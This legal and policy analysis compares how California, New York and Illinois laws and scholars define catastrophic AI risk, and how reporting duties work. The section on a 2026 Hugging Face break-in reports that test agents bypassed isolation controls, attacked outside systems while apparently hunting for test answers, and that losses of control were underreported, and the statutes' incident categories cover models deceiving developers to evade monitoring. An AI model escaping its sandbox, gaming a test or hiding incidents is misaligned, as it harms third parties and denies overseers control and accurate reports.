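# What counts as "catastrophic risk" in AI governance: the definitions used by regulators and by companies

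## What a definition of catastrophic risk has to settle

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), catastrophic risk means the most serious harms that AI systems might cause. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers define the term very differently. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful AI models. Those laws define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage to the public. Within companies, the term usually means a loss that threatens the company itself.

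An event can be catastrophic for a company without meeting a legal definition of catastrophic risk, and an event that meets the definition can leave companies unharmed. In one hypothetical case, a distributor runs its ordering through AI agents and the system fails. The firm is offline for a month and misses payroll, but nobody is hurt. The managers would call this a catastrophe, but it falls outside the definition in California's law. In a second hypothetical case, an attacker gets expert-level help from a powerful AI model, makes a chemical weapon and seriously injures sixty strangers. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, so this case meets it. Yet the company that built the model may remain financially sound, and a retailer that uses the same model to answer customer emails may never notice.

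### Developers and deploying companies

"Companies" here covers two groups, frontier developers and deploying companies. Frontier developers train frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations in training, according to the online archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties under the statute. Deploying companies use AI that somebody else built, as a hospital, a bank or the distributor above might. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish or report anything.

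In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. If a hospital uses a licensed model on its wards, the developer that licensed the model is the one deploying it in that sense, not the hospital. In what follows, however, "deploying company" always means the user. On the natural reading of the statute, such a company can give a licensed model some extra training and remain a user. The 10^26 figure includes both the original training run and later adjustments, but a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself.

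Frontier developers are also businesses that use their own models internally. SB 53 covers that internal use, so a developer may do two separate assessments of the same model, for harm to people outside the company and for harm to its own business.

### Risk, severity and likelihood

Standards bodies define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objective", and Chin (2025) adopts this wording in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin separates the hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event and its consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

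Under that definition, stating a risk requires saying whose objectives are at stake. A state wants to keep its residents alive and a company wants to stay in business, so a month offline is a grave risk to the company but barely a risk to the state. Much of the disagreement over what counts as "catastrophic" comes from such differences in objectives, which exist before anyone sets a numerical threshold.

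Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. Here too the standard wording leaves the victim open: the definition that *AI Harmonics* (2025) takes from the research organization MITRE runs from assets and operations through individuals and organizations to the nation and society. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens at all. Baum (2009), in a review of the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the usual way of combining the two, which is to multiply them:

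risk = probability × magnitude

Baum reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for risks of the highest severity, regardless of their probability. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, but only the second is a global catastrophic risk under this definition.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead proposes expected harm as the common measure for misuse of AI, and on that measure the two risks above are equal. This avoids a fixed threshold's abrupt cutoff, where a single casualty separates an event that falls short at 50 from one that qualifies at 51. But calculating expected harm requires probabilities, and Peter Taylor, an insurance specialist writing in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), points out that emerging technological risks have no loss history from which to estimate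 them.

### Six questions

A definition of catastrophic risk has to specify whose losses count, which kinds of harm count, how much harm must occur and within what event or period, how closely AI must have caused it, and how probable it must be. If a definition leaves any of these out, a court or a risk manager will usually have to decide it later.

The opening examples differ on whose loss counts. A catastrophe for a person may not be one for a company, as Taylor observes, and is even less likely to be one for society. California's definition refers to people and property without specifying who owns the property, so a company's loss can qualify if it is large enough. For example, a theft of more than $1 billion from a single bank would count if a frontier model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. A crash in a developer's share price would not count, because the bill excludes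 lost equity value (analysis for a California Assembly committee, 2025).

Definitions differ in how many kinds of harm they cover. SB 53 covers death, serious injury and property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method (repeated rounds of questions), used a severity scale whose ten columns include environmental damage, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. A total surveillance state rates as "catastrophic" on that scale even if nobody dies, but it would not count under SB 53.

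A definition also has to set a severity threshold, either as a fixed figure or as a share of what the victim can bear. Public definitions tend to use fixed figures. For example, the Property Claims Service, which classifies losses for American insurers, used a nominal $5 million when Taylor wrote. A company's own threshold only makes sense in proportion to its size, because a $5 million loss could put a small distributor out of business but is less than 1% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

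A definition that sets a threshold for harm must also specify the event or period over which harm is counted. SB 53 counts harm "arising from a single incident". If a model gave the same lethal advice to sixty people in sixty towns over a year, the total would exceed the law's threshold of 50, but it is far from clear that this would count as one incident. Slow harms are even harder to fit under this wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists mass unemployment from automation among potential catastrophes, but there is no incident to which that harm could be traced. For a company facing an outage, duration matters most, because an hour offline is a nuisance but a month could put it out of business.

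A definition has to settle how much of a harm to attribute to AI. SB 53 requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm, and excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead separates the harm that would have happened without AI from the harm that AI adds. Suppose an attacker working from library books would have injured forty people, and with a model's help injures sixty. The paper's approach attributes twenty of those injuries to AI. Under the natural reading of SB 53, all sixty count if the contribution was material.

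California's SB 53 specifies the size of the loss but leaves its probability to judgment, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that puts the yearly chance of a sixty-casualty attack at one in 100,000 has no threshold in the law to compare it with. Insurance regulators and Dutch engineers instead fix the probability and then work out how large the loss would be. In Taylor's account, Britain's insurance regulator at the time required insurers to hold enough capital for a year so bad that it had a one-in-200 chance of occurring. Dutch engineers set the height of sea dikes by the water level expected once in 10,000 years.

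### What depends on the wording

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a summary of its assessments with each new frontier model. If a risk falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer can leave it out of both documents.

Reporting also depends on the definition, though less directly. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, and the others refer back to catastrophic risk, so whether a break-in that hurts nobody must be reported depends on how that term is defined. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether that or any other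 incident of the past year had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Europe has a similar problem with a different term. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this, perhaps in part, to doubt about the scope of the duty.

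The label "catastrophic" affects how insurance underwriters price a risk and whether they take it on. They use past claims to assess ordinary losses and computer models to assess infrequent, very large ones. Taylor finds that when the outcome is too uncertain, as with terrorism, commercial insurers may refuse the risk and leave it to governments.

The most drastic consequence of meeting a definition is an order to stop. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, a frontier developer, that would let the government block a model only above the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. SB 53 uses identical figures, but its main purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie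 Endowment. Developers have much more reason to contest the wording of a definition when it could force them to withdraw a product than when a broad definition would only add some disclosure paperwork.

Leaving the term undefined postpones the dispute over what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, objects that the framework never defines "severe risk", even though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

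Some philosophers object to giving catastrophic risk so much weight. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research field organized around catastrophic harm marginalizes bias, privacy and misinformation, and that this affects which experts policymakers listen to. Their argument is about an academic field and applies only partly to statutes, because a legislature can pass a separate privacy law, though legislatures also have limited attention.

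### The older, global sense

Before any of these laws, scholars used "catastrophic" for harm on an enormous scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic loosely described a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. By their standard, an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to count, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion is large enough. They deliberately left the range between these examples vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off, although Baum's review used the pandemic figures as an approximate one.

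They sorted risks by scope (how many people), intensity (how badly) and probability. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, and intensity from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. Global catastrophic risks are at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity, so the missed payroll and the sixty injuries, which are both local, don't qualify.

The extreme case is existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* uses the term for threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. These differ from other catastrophic risks because recovery would be impossible. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

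Writers on AI have mostly kept to this scale. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote of devastating consequences for "vast numbers of people" without giving a figure. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie set theirs at about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, though they count everyone affected and not only the dead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), however, sets the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars, and notes that this matches both SB 53 and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. The legal definition is evidently closer to the one used in emergency management than to the one used in the study of human extinction.

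| Source of the line | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Property Claims Service, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | no figure | $5 million |
| SB 53, in the AGORA copy | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | dozens of casualties | billions of dollars |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, top level | more than 1 million dead | $100 billion and up |
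| Chin | several million dead | no figure |
| Clear case of a global catastrophe, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million dead | $10 trillion |
| Grey and Segerie | about 10% of humanity affected | no figure |

The legal term is therefore far broader than the scholarly one. Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case involves 200,000 times as many people as California's threshold, and it counts only deaths, while California also counts serious injuries. Even the earthquake they ruled out as too small has 200 times as many casualties as the state's threshold.

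In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. That toll is far below the global-scale thresholds, the lowest of which is more than a million deaths. But it is more than a hundred times California's casualty threshold, which would have applied if a frontier model had given the cult expert-level help with the weapon.

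## The definition in California, New York and Illinois law

California enacted the definition first, in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the term in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. New York's lawmakers had passed their own bill, the RAISE Act, with different wording. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that adopted much of the California law and kept several RAISE provisions. The result is the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026.

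Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one core template. Their definitions of "catastrophic risk" differ only in punctuation and in how they write numbers. An argument about a phrase in California's definition therefore applies equally in New York and Illinois, although courts there could reach different answers.

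### What the definition requires

A risk is catastrophic under these laws only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. Something that a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm passes one of two thresholds: over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damaged or lost.
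4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

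The definition requires both a level of harm and certain conduct, but summaries can easily give the impression that either is enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzed the bill for a hearing less than three weeks before the governor signed it. Its synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, omitting the conduct and the serious injuries. An online post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is more accurate and ties the figures to a single incident involving help with weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control.

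The text requires both the figure and the conduct. The list of conduct completes the phrase "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so "any" means that one kind of conduct on the list is enough, but the figure must still be met. The drafting history supports this reading. Before the September amendments, the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to the committee's analysis, legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk.

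In SB 53's definition, the words "arising from a single incident" come straight after "property", and courts sometimes apply a trailing phrase only to the nearest noun. A lawyer could argue that the single incident and the listed conduct limit only the property damage. Any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths would then count, whatever the model did and however many years the deaths took. The argument is weak, because the listed conduct includes murder and assault, which would make little sense if the list applied only to property. Courts are instructed to construe SB 53 liberally, but that probably isn't enough to make them accept this argument.

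### Foreseeability and causation

None of the three legislatures defined "foreseeable" or "material". A court would probably start with negligence law, where a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. The meaning of "material" is less clear. The severity threshold already sets how large the harm must be, so "material" most plausibly refers to probability and excludes risks too unlikely to plan for.

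California's law gives a little more guidance than New York's. The California Legislature said in its findings that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and it named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. A developer would have trouble convincing a California court that nobody could have foreseen those risks. New York's version of the finding doesn't include the examples.

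The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the risk as one that "the frontier model" will materially contribute to the harm. The statute's wording is broader in one respect, because it refers to what the developer does with the model. For example, a thief might copy an unreleased model from a developer's badly secured server, and the copy might help someone make a nerve agent that kills people. The developer never deployed the model, but its storage of the model arguably contributed to the deaths.

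Something can materially contribute to a harm without being its only cause. New York's law explicitly preserves a large frontier developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. California's and Illinois's laws have no equivalent provision. The provision may matter less than it appears to, since none of the three laws makes a developer pay for a catastrophe, and victims have to seek compensation under some other law. The penalties in the three laws are for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own safety framework.

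### Casualties and property

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Property damage has a separate threshold. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million of property therefore meets neither threshold, even though it is surely worse than one that seriously injures 51 people and damages no property.

The laws also leave "serious injury" undefined, so only a court can settle whether serious psychiatric injury counts toward the threshold of 50 people. Elsewhere, all three use the narrower phrases "bodily injury", for critical safety incidents, and "serious physical injury", for emergencies that a developer must disclose within 24 hours. This gives some support to counting psychiatric injury, because the drafters wrote "physical" when they wanted to limit a provision to the body. The opposing argument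 is that "serious injury" takes its meaning from the word "death" next to it.

All three states define property as "tangible or intangible property", which would ordinarily cover bank balances, cryptocurrency and trade secrets as well as buildings and machines. All three also exclude lost equity value. California does so in section 22757.16 and New York in section 1423. Illinois puts the exclusion at the end of its section on civil penalties, but the wording covers the whole act.

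The exclusion covers only a loss in the value of equity. If a model stole shares from a brokerage, the theft could count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves. A fall in the price of a company's bonds is also outside the exclusion, because bonds are debt, but most people would probably say that a price fall is not "damage to" a bond.

### The listed conduct

The test for human involvement differs among the three kinds of conduct. Expert-level help with a nerve agent counts even if a terrorist is fully in charge of the model. For cyberattacks and the listed crimes, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This part of the definition doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack that destroys $5 billion of equipment, but it might cover a gang that starts the model and leaves it unattended.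 The laws don't specify how much oversight is "meaningful", so it is unclear how they apply to the many cases in between, such as when a person checks on the model every few hours.

The clause on evading control refers to a model that itself evades control. The state could argue that the clause also covers the supervised attack, because a jailbroken model (one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards) has escaped its developer's control, but in that case the user does the evading.

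The short list of crimes omits arson, kidnapping, manslaughter and market manipulation, and the weapons clause omits conventional explosives. The definition also excludes most accidents. If a model that runs a hospital's infusion pumps miscalculates doses and kills sixty patients, the error is not a cyberattack and is hard to classify as murder, so it would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. Murder also depends on a state of mind. A court must imagine that a human had done the same thing, but the laws don't specify that human's state of mind.

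Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first covers information that a model outputs if the information is also publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This exclusion doesn't cover actions that an agent takes using the information. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It seems to add nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

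### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is a possibility that a developer assesses in advance, while a critical safety incident has already happened. All three laws use the same four categories of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
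- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

One injured person is enough for the categories on stolen weights and loss of control, compared with 51 for a materialized catastrophic risk. Property damage doesn't count for either category. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped $900 million worth of data without hurting anybody, the loss would be too small to be a materialized catastrophic risk, and the event wouldn't qualify as a loss-of-control incident. The developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception in the process.

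According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes made to SB 53 to answer its opponents narrowed certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

The category of materialized risk is also ambiguous. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but prompt treatment limits the deaths to ten. The most straightforward reading is that the catastrophic risk did not materialize, because the harm stayed below the threshold. But one could also say that the risk was catastrophic when the developer took it, and that the ten deaths resulted from it. The second reading would lead to many more reports of near misses, which would suit the legislature's stated aim of keeping authorities informed of emerging risks, though it strains the word "materialization".

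California's Labor Code has a second version of both definitions, for whistleblowers. This version covers any foundation model of a frontier developer, including models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and counts property damage from stolen weights as a critical safety incident. An employee who assesses these risks can therefore be legally protected when warning the Attorney General about a model that the employer has no duty to assess. The wider wording may be left over from an earlier draft of the law, SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that in July 2025 the main definition also referred to foundation models, and legislators later limited it to frontier models.

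### Where the three laws differ

The states agree on what a catastrophic risk is, but they attach different duties to it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
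| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with wider definitions | None | Yes, with the same definitions |
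| Disclosure statement needed to operate in the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Local rules | State law overrides those on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | No provision | State law overrides all local regulation of frontier models |

The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies can say that it hasn't discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes prolonged deliberation riskier.

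California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a narrower definition of that term leaves cities and counties more room to regulate other risks. The definition has no such effect in Illinois, where cities can't regulate frontier models at all.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. In all three states, the reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones face a penalty for violating it.

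### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models in cybersecurity evaluations had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages.

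The conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, but the harm was too small. Agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without supervision, and evaded their developer's control. Nobody died, and the damage involved five datasets and was far below $1 billion. The break-in was therefore not a catastrophe in the legal sense, although it is good evidence that a worse break-in is foreseeable. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, and requires the developer to send regular summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. After July, OpenAI would find it hard to write a credible assessment that ignored the break-in.

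Did OpenAI have to report the break-in as a critical safety incident? The two injury categories don't apply, and no catastrophic risk materialized, which leaves deception. Assuming that the models exceeded 10^26 operations, three points are open to argument:

- **Whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI.** Getting past a network barrier isn't obviously deceptive. Disguising the traffic so that a monitor would miss it would be.
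- **Whether the exception for evaluations applies.** The agents were in an evaluation, but the exception covers only one "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, and probably not deception of the company running the test.
- **Whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** The laws name no baseline for the increase. The state could point to a real attack on an outside company, while OpenAI could point to how little damage it did.

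The second point supports a duty to report and the other two could go either way, so it's understandable that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office finds the duty unclear. Lost Coast Outpost reports that her new bill would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. Even a correctly filed report would not have been directly available to the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

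California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, neither of which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Both also let him ask for court orders to stop the alleged practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. If a court agrees, that would only partly help a later case under SB 53, because an attack can be foreseeable even if a billion-dollar loss from it is not.

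The complaint also gives some idea of how many incidents can fall below the reporting threshold. It alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about all of them. If nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk materialized, OpenAI would have had to report only the incidents that met the test for deception.

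### Many small frauds

Suppose that a network of AI agents phones 24,000 people over six months, poses as their bank and takes $50,000 from each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Money is property, and theft by false pretense is one of the listed crimes. If no human was meaningfully supervising the agents, whether the fraud meets the definition depends only on whether it counts as a single incident.

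None of the laws defines an incident. Incidents could be counted by cause, so that one scheme run by one network is one incident however many victims it has, or by event, which would make the same scheme 24,000 incidents of $50,000 each. Courts face this problem when an insurance policy has a limit for each "occurrence" and a single cause produces many losses, and their answers depend heavily on the policy's wording. The wording of the AI laws gives only slight clues. A report of a critical safety incident must include "the date" of the incident, which suggests something short, but the Hugging Face attack lasted more than two days and people generally treat it as one event.

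A court would probably be more receptive to the single-incident argument if one operator had committed the frauds under one plan, without long gaps between them. It would be much less receptive if thousands of unconnected swindlers had each used the same model. Those swindlers could do as much total damage, and a developer might foresee their frauds more easily, but only a very loose reading of the definition would treat those frauds as one incident.

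The requirement of no human oversight also leads to a strange result here. A fraudster who listens in on the calls and corrects the agents' scripts is supervising them, which would take the scheme outside the definition even though the victims lose the same amount.

### Suicides

State lawsuits against OpenAI allege that its chatbot played a part in users' suicides. Even if there were more than 50 such deaths, it would be very difficult to present them as a single incident, because each followed a separate series of conversations, in a different place and usually months apart from the others.

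The alleged conduct also fits the definition poorly. Encouraging a suicide is not help with a weapon of mass destruction, and California treats it as a separate crime from murder. The remaining possibility is evading control, but "evading" suggests that a chatbot has got free of something, which is more than giving a dangerous answer against its developer's rules. The alleged suicides are therefore almost certainly outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however strong the states' claims may be under other laws.

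A suicide linked to chatbot conversations might still count as a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes a single death, but the laws don't define loss of control. If the phrase covers a model that persistently ignores its developer's safety instructions, one suicide could trigger the duty to report. If it covers only a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down, an ordinary chatbot conversation wouldn't qualify. The narrower meaning fits better with the findings, where loss of control appears alongside hacking and biological attacks. A court would still have to choose between the two meanings, and a developer that adopted the broader one would have far more to report.

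### An outage that destroys nothing

In the last case, a frontier model takes down a large payment network for three days. Shops lose $2 billion in sales. No data disappears, no equipment breaks and nobody is hurt.

Whether the outage qualifies depends first on its cause. If the model was helping to run the network and made a mistake, none of the listed conduct occurred, so the outage doesn't qualify, however large the loss. If the model attacked the network without supervision, or shut it down while evading its operators, that conduct is on the list, and the outcome depends on whether $2 billion in lost sales is "damage to, or loss of, property".

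Lost future sales probably don't count as property damage, because a business doesn't own sales it hasn't made. The laws do cover intangible property, however, and a lawyer for the state could argue from the exclusion for equity. If lost economic value never counted as property damage, the legislatures would have had no reason to exclude equity. Excluding only equity may therefore have left other kinds of lost value in. More likely, legislators were being cautious, since the committee's analysis lists the equity exclusion among the changes made to address opposition. The state would have a stronger argument about existing contracts, because a company's rights under them can be intangible property. An outage that made those rights worthless could count as property damage, unlike the loss of a walk-in customer.

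Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If the attackers' model demanded a ransom and the network paid $1.1 billion, the payment would be lost property, and extortion is on the list. Spoiled stock would also count, but only for its value. Either kind of loss could leave a shop owner equally unable to pay the rent.

### Who decides

For now, developers make most of these decisions themselves. A large frontier developer sets and applies its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that has an incident decides whether it qualifies and must give its reasons in the report. In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents, though they will rarely know what happened inside a company.

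The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that publicly adopts a narrow but defensible reading of "single incident" is therefore fairly safe. The exemption doesn't cover failures to report, so a developer that relies on the same reading to justify not reporting takes a greater risk.

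A court can interpret the definition only if someone brings a case. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York also gives its Attorney General that power and bars private lawsuits under its act. California employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and such a case could require a judge to interpret the Labor Code's version of the definition.

A court would also need evidence of what the model did and who was watching it, most of which will be in the developer's logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the three states require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This matters most for the parts of the definition that require detailed evidence, such as whether oversight was meaningful or whether a model deceived its developer.

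Some regulators have more power than others to fill gaps in the definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the amended act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may be able to clarify terms such as "single incident" by regulation, and from 2028 its yearly reports must include any changes it recommends to the law. Illinois will require similar recommendations from 2029.

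California's agencies have less room to change the definition. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no instruction to review "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and its only express power to make regulations under the act is to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules. Any change to the definition's wording has to come from the legislature, where Bauer-Kahan's bill would also lower the casualty figure.

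This arrangement is easier to defend for disclosure than for incident reports. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Little is lost if a developer assesses a borderline risk that the law didn't cover, but an agency can't review an incident it never hears about. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices California has to make early in implementation, and they want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The present wording makes that difficult because triage can begin only after a developer has decided that an incident is reportable.

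In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California ties these standards to the existing definition, a dispute over what "single incident" means could determine whether a developer may release a model.

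## The dispute over how many deaths and how much damage

California legislators tried two other sets of figures before they settled on 50 casualties and $1 billion. The committee that analyzed the bills recorded almost no reasons for the changes.

### From "mass casualties" to 50

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists four kinds in the version of June 2024:

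- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that autonomously does something that would be a serious or violent felony for a human
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill set no minimum number for "mass casualties". The $500 million figure didn't apply to weapons, so a radiological device that made a business district unusable but hurt few people would have counted only under the last item.

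SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. The committee called this a bare minimum for "extreme cases", but gave no basis for the $500 million figure in its summary of the bill. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post that broadly supported the bill, suggested that legislators might raise the threshold for hazardous capabilities.

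Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee later quoted, he objected to which models the bill covered. He argued that it applied strict standards to the largest models even for basic functions, and that smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included a casualty figure. The July 2025 version defined a risk as catastrophic if it involved more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee wrote that this high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason for a high number, but it would support 40 or 1,000 equally well. The committee also cited advice from the governor's expert working group to concentrate on marginal risk,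 the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This advice helps explain the list of conduct in the definition, because the committee argued that each item used to require an expert, but it doesn't explain the casualty threshold.

New York's legislature had chosen similar figures a month earlier. Kiowa County Press reported that the original RAISE Act set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

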